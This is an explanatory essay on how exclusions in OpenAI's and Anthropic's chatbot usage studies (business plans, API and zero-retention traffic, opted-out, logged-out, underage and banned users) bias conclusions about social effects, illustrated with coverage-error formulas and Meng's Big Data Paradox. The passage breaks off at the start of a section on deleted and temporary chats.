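# Who Is Missing from Chatbot Providers' Usage Data, and How That Skews Conclusions about Social Effects

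## How usage studies are made and how missing users bias them

Chatbot usage data are a provider's records of people's conversations with its chatbot. A provider is a company that runs a chatbot or sells access to the model behind it. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, both publish studies of these records. People cite the results in public arguments about how much chatbot use is for work, who uses chatbots, and how many people turn to them for company or comfort.

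Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, while a provider can count what they typed. But it can count only the conversations that reach its records and that its own rules allow it to analyse. The records also omit off-platform outcomes, meaning consequences outside the chat such as a hospital admission or a lost job, unless the user comes back and writes about them. These gaps cause the most difficulty for questions about heavy users, who use the chatbot far more than is typical, and vulnerable users, who are at higher risk of harm from a conversation because of age, mental illness or acute crisis. Both groups are small, so a rule that excludes a small share of all conversations can exclude a large share of theirs.

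### What the log contains

A usage log is the provider's stored record of conversations and account activity. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (*How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025) used OpenAI's log when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The researchers had the text of the messages, the number of messages each user sent each day, and each user's first message date, country of registration, subscription plan and self-reported age in bands of five to seven years.

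OpenAI's usage data lacks some information a social scientist would want. The company does not collect users' gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names. It also has no record of users' occupations, so the researchers relied on an outside vendor, which supplied employment categories from public sources for about 130,000 users and released results only for groups of at least 100. The log also counts accounts rather than people, so someone with two email addresses appears as two users, and a visitor without an account who clears the browser's cookies is counted as a new person.

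### From conversations to percentages

Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. The table they drew from was already a sample, and OpenAI had changed its sampling rate over time, so they weighted the messages to match the true volume. Because they took only one message per conversation, an exchange of two messages counts as much as an exchange of two hundred.

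Next, a language-model tool called Privacy Filter stripped personal details from the text. A second language model labelled each message by whether it was related to work, which of 24 topics it covered, and whether the user was asking for information, requesting some output or expressing something. The researchers also gave this model up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own, and limited each message to 5,000 characters. They then added up the labels and published the share of messages with each one, without anyone on the team reading the messages. To check the labels, they compared the model's with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

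The most important finding for social effects was that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play.

*Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes an Anthropic tool that groups conversations without starting from a list of topics. For each conversation, it computes or extracts "facets", such as the language, the number of turns or the task the user wants done. It turns one of these into an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar texts close together) and groups the conversations with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary, leaving out private information. The system then sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad themes to thousands of narrow ones. Along the way, it drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations,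 and another model reads the remaining summaries and removes any that still contain private details.

A fixed list of uses misses any that nobody thought to include, but Clio can find such a use if enough people share it to form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial transcripts whose topics they knew, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence of how well Clio sorts conversations, but not of whose conversations are missing. The team's analysis of a million Claude conversations covered only the Free and Pro plans, leaving out the Team and Enterprise plans, API traffic (requests that software sends straight to the model) and customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after answering.

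Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic (2026) reports a pilot in which three research groups each used the tool to study their own questions in roughly 250,000 conversations.

### Who drops out before sampling

Chatterji and colleagues are open about whom they left out. In order, the exclusions are:

1. **Business, enterprise and education plans.** Only consumer plans remain (Free, Plus and Pro), meaning accounts that an individual manages.
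2. **Users who opted out of model training.** A user who switches off the use of their conversations for training also leaves the study.
3. **Self-reported minors.** The rule applies to anyone who gave an age under 18.
4. **Deleted conversations.**
5. **Deactivated or banned accounts.**
6. **Logged-out users.** ChatGPT has worked without an account since April 2024, but these messages entered the researchers' data only in March 2025, so they dropped them throughout for consistency.

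They describe logged-out users as a minority of users over the period. They give no number for any of the other groups when they list the exclusions.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release called Signals. The current edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), was updated on 26 October 2026 and runs to September 2026. It explicitly states only the first of the six exclusions. The data come from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts and exclude enterprise use and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) stated more firmly in the spring that consumer-only figures understate total workplace and educational use. Limiting the data to accounts should also exclude logged-out visitors, but OpenAI does not mention them, or opt-outs, minors, deleted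 chats or bans.

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) refers readers to a data dictionary for its method. Version 1.0 of that dictionary, which covers messages up to December 2025, confirms that enterprise messages are excluded and limits the data to accounts with a declared age of at least 18. Read literally, this rule is stricter than the one in the 2025 study, which removed declared minors but kept accounts with no stated age. OpenAI may not have intended the difference, since its February report on the first Signals release (OpenAI, 2026) gives the looser rule. That report also lists training opt-outs among the exclusions. A copy of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* page from the same release, hosted outside OpenAI's site, adds deleted conversations and deactivated or banned accounts. It also describes a change in sampling. Signals samples messages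 directly, without first picking conversations, and this shifts some of the reported shares.

The same exclusions probably still apply to version 3.0, but this isn't certain, because OpenAI's rules vary between publications. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* excludes banned users, under-18s and also anyone who sent no messages for 28 days after creating an account. Anyone comparing two OpenAI percentages has to check that both describe the same people.

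### Population, frame and sample

Whether an exclusion biases a conclusion depends on what the conclusion is about. In survey statistics, the target population is the people or conversations that a conclusion is about, the sampling frame is the part of the log a study can draw from, and the sample is what it draws. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, the frame is roughly the undeleted conversations of logged-in consumer users in good standing who did not opt out of training and did not give an age under 18. The sample is the 1.1 million messages.

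None of the six exclusions biases the claim that users inside this frame mostly use ChatGPT for things other than work, because the claim is only about those users. If the same data are used to claim that people in general mostly use ChatGPT for things other than work, the missing business accounts become a source of error.

Chatterji and colleagues call their data a "representative sample of ChatGPT conversations", which is fair for the conversations they sampled from but doubtful for any wider group. Their count of 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025 is exact and covers all consumer plans, but they split it into 716 million work messages and 1,911 million others using shares estimated from the restricted sample. The split is right only if the consumer messages left out of the sample, such as those of minors and of people who opted out, contain the same mix of work and leisure. The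 mix may be nearly the same overall, but that seems unlikely for schoolchildren.

Coverage bias is the error that arises when people outside the sampling frame differ from those inside it. It is a form of selection bias, which occurs whenever the chance of being observed is related to what is being measured.

Sampling error is the luck of the draw. A different random million messages would give a slightly different percentage. For the 1.9% figure this hardly matters: treating the 1.1 million messages as a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is about 0.03 percentage points either way. (The weighting would widen it a little.)

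Measurement error is a wrong or ill-fitting label on a message that the study did observe. It can happen even when the classifier follows its instructions perfectly, because similar messages can fall under different topics. OpenAI's examples for its classifier put "Im feeling worried" under relationships and personal reflection, but "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" under games and role play. They put a request for tips on reducing stress under health and self-care, and a message in which a user describes an awesome day and asks about the chatbot's day under greetings and chitchat. The 1.9% of messages labeled relationships and personal reflection is therefore not a measure of all the companionship or emotional support in ChatGPT, which could fall under at least four topics.

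Anthropic has a similar problem with wording. Claude answers the researcher's question for every conversation, and Anthropic found that a poorly phrased question can put conversations into misleading categories. These mistakes are hard to catch, since nobody is allowed to read the conversations. The outside groups first tested their questions on WildChat, but some questions that worked well there worked poorly on Claude conversations because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

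### How large the coverage error is

Coverage bias follows a short formula. Let c be the share of the target population that the frame covers, p_in the rate of some trait inside the frame, and p_out the rate outside it. The true rate is the weighted average of the two:

true rate = c × p_in + (1 − c) × p_out

A flawless study of the log, with no sampling error and no wrong labels, gives p_in. Subtract the true rate from p_in, collect terms, and what remains is the error:

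log figure − true rate = (1 − c) × (p_in − p_out)

As an invented example, suppose the trait is showing signs of a mental-health crisis in a given week, the frame covers 80% of users, and the rate is 0.2% inside the frame and 0.6% outside it. The true rate is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 0.6% = 0.28%, so the log figure of 0.2% is too low by 0.08 percentage points. Among 700 million weekly users, that gap is 560,000 people, and the true total is 40% higher than the log-based estimate.

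The formula has two factors, and the error is zero if either factor is zero. If opting out of training is unrelated to mood, a third of users could opt out without biasing a figure about mood. When a trait is rare, though, the relative error can be large even with high coverage. In another invented example, the frame covers 99% of users, and the trait's rate is 0.01% among them and 1% among everyone else. The true rate is then just under 0.02%, but the rate measured from the log is 0.01%, about half the true rate.

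Coverage must also be measured in the same unit as the rate. Logged-out visitors might be a sizable share of users but send a much smaller share of messages. Leaving them out would then distort "percent of users" more than "percent of messages".

When several groups are excluded, each adds a term to the error equal to its share of the target population times the gap between p_in and its own rate. (A user who is both under 18 and opted out counts once.) These terms can cancel. For example, if the frame still covers 80% of users with a rate of 0.2%, the rest might be business users (12% of the total, with a rate of 0.05%) and everyone else outside the frame (8%, with a rate of 0.6%). Excluding the business users makes the log figure 0.018 percentage points too high, and excluding the others makes it 0.032 points too low. The true rate is 0.214%, close to the 0.2% in the log. A long list of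 exclusions therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large error, and guessing the error's direction from a single excluded group is risky.

The formula also shows how far the real figure of 1.9% could shift. Suppose a fifth of all ChatGPT messages lay outside the frame and 5% of those concerned relationships and personal reflection. Both numbers are guesses for illustration. The share across all messages would then be about 2.5%, a shift more than twenty times the sampling margin. The broad conclusion that such messages are a minor part of ChatGPT use would stand, but a claim about how many people send them would have much weaker support.

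Researchers cannot measure p_out from the log. They can compute worst-case bounds or reweight the sample, but every such correction requires an assumption about p_out from outside the log.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Neither factor in the error formula contains the sample size. Scale is also the cheap part of these studies. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio over 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so a provider that wants ten times the data can have it. In the invented crisis example, where the log rate is 0.2% and the true rate 0.28%, this is what a typical study would report at different sizes:

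| Users sampled from the frame | 95% interval around the log figure | Does it contain the true 0.28%? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.11% to 0.29% | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.17% to 0.23% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 0.191% to 0.209% | No |
| 10,000,000 | 0.197% to 0.203% | No |

Only the smallest study has an interval that includes the right answer, and only because that interval is so wide. As the studies get larger, their intervals narrow around the wrong number. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

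Meng, a statistician at Harvard, derived a general expression for the gap between a sample average and the population average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest across the population. The most important term is ρ, the correlation across the whole population between a person's value of that quantity and whether that person is in the data. The expression is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any dataset, random or not. Random sampling keeps ρ to about one over the square root of the population size. When people select themselves into the data, ρ need not be that small, and in a large population even a weak correlation can make the error much larger than it would be in a random sample of the same size.

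His main example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, Meng estimated that the correlation between reporting one's vote and intending to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005, which most analysts would treat as zero. If data of this quality covered 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, then f = 0.01, (1 − f) / f is 99, and the squared error is 0.005² × 99, or about 0.0025, times σ². A simple random sample of 400 people has about the same expected squared error, σ² / 400, so the bias reduces the effective sample size by 99.98%, from 2.3 million to about 400.

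The coverage formula is a special case of Meng's expression. If the data cover the entire frame, f equals c, and for a trait that people either have or lack, the product of his three terms is (1 − c) × (p_in − p_out). In the invented crisis example, ρ is about −0.03. By Meng's measure, classifying every account in the frame without error would be as accurate as using a random sample of about 4,400 people from the whole user population. If the provider analyses only a small random part of the frame, ρ moves closer to zero, but the square root grows enough to offset this, so the error stays at 0.08 points on average.

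Large logs are still useful, and Meng says it would be foolish to ignore big datasets merely because they are not random samples. When combining sources, he advises giving a small, well-drawn sample far more weight than its size suggests. A modest survey of chatbot use that reaches opted-out and logged-out people could therefore deserve as much weight as a million log entries in estimates about the whole population.

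Meng's one condition is that the recorded values are correct, and a study that relies on a language model's labels only partly meets it. In the invented frame with a true rate of 0.2%, a classifier that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 0.18% of users correctly and almost 0.1% by mistake. The published figure would be 0.28%, the same as the rate in the full population, because the false alarms happen to make up for the missing users. More than a third of the flagged users would not be in crisis, and a provider that improved its classifier would move the published figure further from the truth.

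## Business accounts, zero-retention customers and API traffic

Much chatbot use at work is missing from the consumer samples behind the best-known findings. An employee may use ChatGPT through an account the employer manages, or use a program with a built-in model and no visible chatbot. How much the provider can see depends on how the text reaches it.

### Four routes to the same model

With an employer-managed account, a company or school buys access for its people, who use the provider's own app. The provider has the text and knows which organisation each account belongs to, and sometimes it knows much more. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to workers' roles and, for listed companies, to financial data. Six months after adoption, its worker-level sample covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages.

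An API customer, such as a bank sorting its email or a start-up running its own chatbot, pays by the token (a word or piece of a word). The provider can usually analyse the text it receives, at least for a while, and knows which customer's software sent it.

A business can also buy access to the same model from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Arrangements differ, but the cloud company normally holds the contract and handles the requests, so the model's developer earns money from the use but doesn't have the text. Microsoft also sells chatbots under its own name. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) studies one of them, M365 Copilot Chat, and describes it as an everyday assistant across many occupations. Those workers appear in Microsoft's statistics even if another company trained the model.

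A business can add zero data retention to another type of access, most often the API. The provider still has to bill the customer, so it may know that a hospital chain used forty million tokens in March, but it has no record of whether they were used for appointment reminders or for conversations with patients in crisis.

| Route | Does the provider have the text? | Does it know who is writing? |
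|---|---|---|
| Employer-managed account | Yes, for as long as the contract allows | The account and the organisation, sometimes the job role |
| Direct API | Usually, for a limited time | Only the customer whose software sent the request |
| Model resold by a cloud company | Usually not | Usually not |
| Zero data retention | Only while answering | The paying customer |

### Never stored, off limits or left out

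Providers delete text covered by zero data retention, so later studies cannot use it. A provider could in principle have a classifier label each request before deletion and keep only the totals, if the contract allowed that. Providers keep other business text for a time, for instance to check for abuse, but the contract rules out using it for research. They could study this text if the customer gave permission.

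Providers sometimes exclude text that they could study. OpenAI's 2025 study excluded all Enterprise messages, but a year later the company's researchers were classifying millions of them. Unless the terms changed in between, neither storage nor contracts prevented OpenAI from including at least some customers' messages in the 2025 study. Anthropic made a similar choice in the September 2025 report of its Economic Index, a series on the tasks people use Claude for. It excluded from its Claude.ai sample any conversations that its systems had flagged as possible trust and safety violations.

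Providers often don't explain in their published reports why some usage is missing. For the API part of the same report, Anthropic sampled a million transcripts from a pool of customers who made up roughly half of its direct API usage. It says the analysis respects its contracts and retention policies, but doesn't explain why the other half is missing. Zero retention, contractual limits and Anthropic's own choices could all be part of the reason.

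The pool is missing half of direct API traffic. In the pool, 44% of transcripts matched tasks from computer and mathematical occupations. The figure for all direct API traffic would be 22% if none of the missing half matched such tasks, and 72% if all of it did. The true figure is surely much nearer to 44%, but that is a judgement about the missing customers, because the million transcripts don't include them.

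Customers with zero retention are unlikely to be a random sample of businesses. A clinic or a law firm has more reason to ask for it than a shop generating product descriptions, so sensitive conversations may be more likely to go unrecorded. This would bias studies of distress, because distress is probably more common in the missing conversations than in the retained ones, and the provider has no way to check.

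### Text without a person

If a start-up builds a companion app on the API and 200,000 people talk to it, the provider's account records show one customer. They don't show how many people are writing, how old they are, or whether someone who wrote on Monday wrote again on Tuesday. The same is true of a therapy bot or a maths tutor for children. OpenAI removes self-declared minors from its consumer sample, but there is no equivalent rule for API traffic because the account holder is a company.

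A provider can learn something about an app's users from the text of its requests. An app usually sends standing instructions with each request, and these may describe, for example, a tutor for ten-year-olds. A developer can also include an anonymous code for each user, which would help the provider count them. So the provider may well be able to tell what kind of app it is serving, but it will have much more trouble telling how many vulnerable people use the app and how often.

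Chatterji and colleagues note that the conversations in WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI and Anthropic both used for testing, took place on a third party's chatbot that reached OpenAI's models through the API. They look like ChatGPT conversations, and the people in them may have thought of them that way, but no sample of ChatGPT's consumer plans would have included them.

The unit of counting also differs, because each record in Anthropic's API sample is one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. If 1,000 such records showed someone in distress, they could come from 1,000 people who each wrote once or 20 people who each wrote 50 times. On a consumer plan, the provider could tell which by counting accounts.

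Some API traffic is automated, with no person typing messages to the model. Anthropic put 1.9% of its API transcripts in a cluster about processing and evaluating business and recruitment data. When an employer uses Claude to process job applications, the applicant has the most at stake but may never have used a chatbot.

### How much work the consumer figures miss

OpenAI's 2025 study put 716 million of the 2,627 million daily consumer messages in June 2025 down to work, or 27%. Suppose that the excluded business, enterprise and education plans carried another 400 million work messages a day. (The number is invented.) The work share of all ChatGPT messages would then be

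(716 + 400) / (2,627 + 400) = 1,116 / 3,027 = 37%

Other guesses give other answers:

| Invented work messages on excluded plans, millions a day | Work share of all messages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 400 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 47% |
| 1,195 | 50% |

The claim that most ChatGPT messages have nothing to do with work would therefore hold unless the excluded plans carried about 1.2 billion work messages a day. At 20 messages per worker per day, that would take 60 million workers. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) mentions more than 1 million business customers, so each would need about 60 such workers on average. That seems too many for mid-2025, though not absurd. Far fewer excluded work messages would be enough to change the exact figure of 27%.

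Adding API traffic to this sum would make little sense, because API calls are often not messages that a person typed. Coding agents create the same problem within one company's products. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, over 28 days. Fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the output tokens on those plans. On business and enterprise plans, 17.3% of users used it, and it produced 63.3% of the output tokens. A consumer study that excludes Codex, as OpenAI's Signals data do, therefore omits about a sixth of the generated text, even though it loses almost no users.

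### When a falling share means that people moved

Technical help fell from 12% of the messages in OpenAI's consumer sample in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API, to code editors with AI built in, and to agents such as Codex, none of which the sample includes. The drop therefore does not necessarily mean that people became less interested in using AI for programming and calculation.

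"How People Use ChatGPT" raises the possibility that some technical help moved to coding tools. Technical messages on consumer accounts still increased because total volume grew so quickly. They rose from about 54 million a day (12% of 451 million) to about 131 million (5% of 2,627 million), though these estimates are rough because the shares are for July and the counts for June. Had technical help kept its 12% share, there would have been about 315 million such messages a day. Some of the missing 184 million may have gone to coding tools, but they may also never have been sent anywhere. If newer uses are mostly recipes and emails, the technical share falls even if no programmers leave.

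Technical help also fell as a share of work messages, from 18% to just over 10%, so growth in leisure use is not the whole explanation. But Johnston and colleagues date the first, limited release of Codex to April 2025, so Codex can account for only the last few months of the decline. The category also covers more than code. Over the whole year, programming was 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%, and a better code editor hardly explains why people would stop asking for calculations. Some migration is likely, but its size can't be determined from one channel's data.

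Anthropic can compare usage on Claude.ai with its API traffic. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of its Economic Index, reports that since August 2025 the share of computer and mathematical tasks had risen by 14% in API traffic and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai. Anthropic attributes this to coding work moving to the API, where Claude Code, its coding agent, had become a large part of the sample.

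That is better evidence than OpenAI's, but it doesn't quite match the published shares. The September report put computer and mathematical tasks at 36% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025. The January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), put them at 34% for November, down from a peak of 40% in March 2025, and the March edition put them at 35% for February 2026. An 18% fall from 36% would leave about 30%. Perhaps the 18% rests on a different definition, but the two sets of figures can't be read as one series, and the decline on Claude.ai is less certain than the summary suggests.

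Other uses of Claude.ai also changed between November and February. Coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Each of these changes affects coding's share of conversations even if no coder switches tools.

The units also differ, because Claude Code splits a piece of work into smaller API calls and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. In August 2025, coding made up 36% of Claude.ai conversations and 44% of API records. Suppose there were 100 of each, and six coding jobs moved from chat to the API with no change in the total amount of coding. The coding share on Claude.ai would fall to 32% (30 of 94). The API share would rise to 47% (50 of 106) if each job became one record, or to 65% (104 of 160) if the agent split each job into ten calls.

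These shares also don't come from tracking the same developers from one product to the other, which a finding of migration would strictly require.

Comparisons between companies are similarly difficult. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their 4.2% figure for programming on ChatGPT with an earlier Anthropic study's figure of 33% of work-related Claude conversations. They think the two companies have different kinds of users, and they point out that the Claude figure counts only conversations with a possible link to an occupation. Comparing only work use narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Technical help, which includes programming, made up just over 10% of ChatGPT's work messages in July 2025, so Claude's programming share was still roughly three times as high, and a researcher with only one company's logs would badly misjudge the importance of programming.

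The channel also affects conclusions about whether people work with AI or delegate to it. In August 2025, 77% of Anthropic's API transcripts showed what it calls automation, mostly full delegation of a task, and 12% showed augmentation, where the person learns or refines the result with the model. On Claude.ai the split was nearly even. A later Anthropic report, on data from spring 2026, found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. If bloggers switch to Claude Code, the chat log will contain less collaborative writing, and someone who reads only that log won't know that the same people have begun to delegate.

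Some conclusions are similar for both channels. In the January edition, Anthropic estimated from Claude.ai conversations that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade, and the estimate from its API sample was the same. API use covers a narrower range of tasks, which lowers the estimate, but saves more time per task, which raises it. Adjusting for failed tasks reduces the estimates to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. These differences between the channels roughly cancel by chance, which a reader with data from only one channel couldn't have known.

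### Are trends safer than levels?

By the coverage formula, the error in any month is (1 − c) × (p_in − p_out), so it cancels in a comparison between two months only if that product is the same in both. People who use log studies often grant that the level may be off but still rely on the trend, reasoning that the same gap distorts every month alike.

When use migrates out of the consumer log, the log's coverage and the technical shares inside and outside it can all change at once. If the log covers 90% of all use in the first year, and the technical share is 12% inside it and 30% outside, the true share is 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 30% = 13.8%. If the log covers 70% in the second year, and the shares are 5% inside and 34.3% outside, the true share is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 34.3%, which is again 13.8%. The technical share in the log falls by seven points, although the true share is unchanged. In this example,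 the log's trend is less reliable than its first-year level, which was wrong by less than two points.

Chatterji and colleagues grouped ChatGPT users by sign-up date and found that the shift away from work happened mainly within each group, so newcomers with different habits are not the main cause. But the same pattern could appear if existing users moved their work messages to employer accounts. For example, when someone who joined in 2023 receives an employer account in 2025 and uses it for work, their personal account stays in the 2023 group and appears to show a turn to leisure. Such moves can't be the main explanation on consumer plans, where work messages more than tripled in a year, from 213 million to 716 million a day. They could still partly explain why work messages grew more slowly than non-work messages.

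The defence is much stronger over short periods. In the spring 2026 data, Anthropic found tax-related conversations eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. They stayed near that level on deadline day and dropped sharply on April 16. People don't change employers' contracts or install coding agents in such numbers overnight, so coverage was almost certainly stable and the spike is real. The rise in personal use at weekends, from around 35% of chats to just under 50%, is also credible, especially because Claude Code and the API showed a similar pattern from a lower base. Measuring a change that builds up over a year, while customers are switching products, requires data from every major channel.

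### What the newer samples cover

Providers have started to publish such data. Anthropic has included direct API traffic since September 2025, and its spring 2026 report adds Claude Code and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. That report also samples continuously, whereas the earlier ones each used a single week of Claude.ai chats. OpenAI's business counterpart to its Signals data first appeared as B2B Signals in *How frontier firms are pulling ahead*, and a later edition, *Enterprise signals*, has data to June 2026.

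| Source | Now covers | Omits or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 data | Claude.ai Free and Pro; customers with about half of direct API usage | The other half of direct API usage; cloud resale |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 data | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and direct API traffic | Cloud resale; the people behind API requests |
| OpenAI, individual data to September 2026 | Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts | Enterprise use and Codex |
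| OpenAI, enterprise data to June 2026 | ChatGPT and Codex use by firm, function and industry; how intensively each industry uses the API | How it treats customers with zero retention |

The last gap matters because the enterprise report mixes two kinds of evidence. OpenAI needs only usage counts to rank firms by output tokens, and it can have those counts even for customers whose text it doesn't keep. But it needs the text to determine that writing is the most common use of ChatGPT at work, and it used a sample of more than 10 million messages for that finding. The ranking and the sample may therefore cover different firms, and OpenAI doesn't list any exclusions that would show whether they do.

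Its headline finding is that "frontier" firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. The 8.3 figure isn't comparable with the gap of 3.5 reported in the first edition, which defined frontier firms as those at the 95th percentile of usage and compared them per worker. The later edition takes the top 10% and compares them per active user. OpenAI also reselects the top 10% each month, so the gap can widen because a different set of firms had a very busy June. The increase therefore doesn't by itself show that the same leading firms are pulling away.

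Every one of these firms is a paying customer, so the data are limited as evidence about workplaces in general. The 2025 enterprise report added a survey of 9,000 workers, but they too came from almost 100 enterprises that OpenAI could reach. TechInformed set OpenAI's enterprise study beside a nationally representative US survey. More than half of active ChatGPT Enterprise users used it for documentation or technical writing at least once in a week, and large shares used it for research, planning or legal work. Among US firms that used AI, nearly 60% used it in only one to three business functions. TechInformed rightly warns against comparing the percentages directly, since one describes users and the other firms, but the Enterprise log is still a poor guide to the average American workplace.

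### Effects on workers that stay out of sight

Better coverage of business accounts mostly shows what workers ask for, and it is harder to see whether the work is making them less skilled. In the January edition, Anthropic estimated that AI's direct effect would be to deskill jobs on average. The estimate starts from O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. Anthropic used a statistical model to predict how many years of schooling each task requires. The average was 13.2 years across the economy and 14.4 for the tasks that appear in Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic then removed the Claude tasks from each job and looked at what remained. Travel agents would lose tour planning (13.5 years) but still print tickets (12.0) and collect payment (11.5). Property managers' work would become more skilled, because they would do less bookkeeping and still negotiate.

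Anthropic observed no travel agents for this calculation, which assumes that a task leaves the job once people use Claude for it and draws on chat, where a person is still involved. A task more plausibly leaves the job when a travel company automates its planning through the API, and Anthropic lists the study of such production workflows as future work. Chat logs also wouldn't directly reveal lost skill, because an analyst who can no longer write a formula unaided and one who is merely saving time send the same request and get the same good answer.

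The spring 2026 report comes closer by linking usage to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Of these, 68% said they learn more with AI, and those who most often delegated whole tasks reported learning at about the same rate as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and "do not rule out skill erosion". Women made up only 12% of the linked sample. The survey also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so workers who stopped using Claude when they lost their jobs were unlikely to be included.

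In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji and colleagues found especially intense use among early-career workers. These workers may be learning faster, or they may be skipping the practice that their seniors had, and usage records are consistent with both. The study also found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee, according to Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026). That finding doesn't help much here, because revenue per employee can stay flat while employees' skills, hours or security change considerably.

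Employer monitoring is even harder to study from logs, because it affects what people type. Depending on the plan and its settings, an employer may be able to review conversations on accounts it manages, and workers who suspect this will probably take a health worry or a complaint about their manager to a personal account. The enterprise log would then contain few signs of distress even if the workplace was unhappy, and the consumer log would contain the worry without linking it to an employer. An employer can also use the API to score its staff's emails or phone calls. The provider might find a cluster of requests from one company about evaluating employees, but the employees themselves would not appear as users. Any record of whether someone missed a promotion because of the scores would be in the company's personnel files.

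## People who opt out, delete chats, stay logged out, are under age or are banned

An employee who discusses a worry on a personal account can still keep it out of the provider's research, for instance by deleting the conversation afterwards. Business data are missing because of a contract or a product, while consumer data can also be missing because of what the user did or who the user is. A user's actions and characteristics can both be closely connected with what a study is trying to measure.

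### Opting out of training

ChatGPT has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which lets OpenAI train on a user's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it is on by default for personal accounts, and users can turn it off without losing their chat history. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on that whole conversation. Voice mode and Codex have separate settings.

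OpenAI describes the opt-out setting only in terms of training, but someone who used it just to keep one sensitive chat out of future models also removed their unrelated chats, such as recipe questions, from the study by Chatterji and colleagues.

Anthropic introduced a similar arrangement later. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), which compares six developers' privacy policies, found that until September of that year Anthropic trained on Claude conversations only if the user had explicitly opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated August 28, asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training on their chats, and they could not continue using Claude after October 8 without choosing. Anthropic can keep new or resumed chats for five years if users agree, while its earlier 30-day retention rule still applies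 if they refuse. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classes this as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now train on the data unless the user disables the setting.

It is less clear whether opting out of training also removes a person from Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes the tool's privacy safeguards but doesn't mention the training choice. The two seem to be separate. When Tamkin and colleagues drew their random sample of Claude conversations in 2024, Anthropic was training only on data from users who had opted in. If the study had been limited to those users, its sample would have consisted of unusual volunteers, and Tamkin and colleagues don't describe it that way. So opting out removes people from OpenAI's 2025 study but probably not from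 Anthropic's research, which could explain some of the difference between the two companies' figures.

Neither company appears to have published its opt-out rate. The nearest thing to an estimate is a survey of what users know, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). It screened 3,270 British adults, representative by age, gender and ethnicity, in June and July 2024. About a third used a chatbot at least weekly, and the final sample included 906 of these regular users. Of the 906, 53.8% did not know that a provider could use their data to improve its models. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out, and 76.5% were unsure.

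People rarely switch off a setting they have never heard of, so the true opt-out rate among regular British users in 2024 was probably below 14%. Awareness may not have improved much since. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* from June 2026, 53% of respondents didn't know or weren't sure that companies train on chats, though DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and the sample was different. Claude's opt-out rate could be much higher than ChatGPT's, because Anthropic made every user choose whether to allow training on their chats.

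If the opt-out rate is low, excluding those users can't by itself change a broad finding much. For example, if opted-out users sent 10% of ChatGPT's consumer messages and wrote about relationships and personal reflection twice as often as everyone else, the share of messages on those topics would rise only from OpenAI's figure of 1.9% to about 2.1%.

### Deleted and temporary chats

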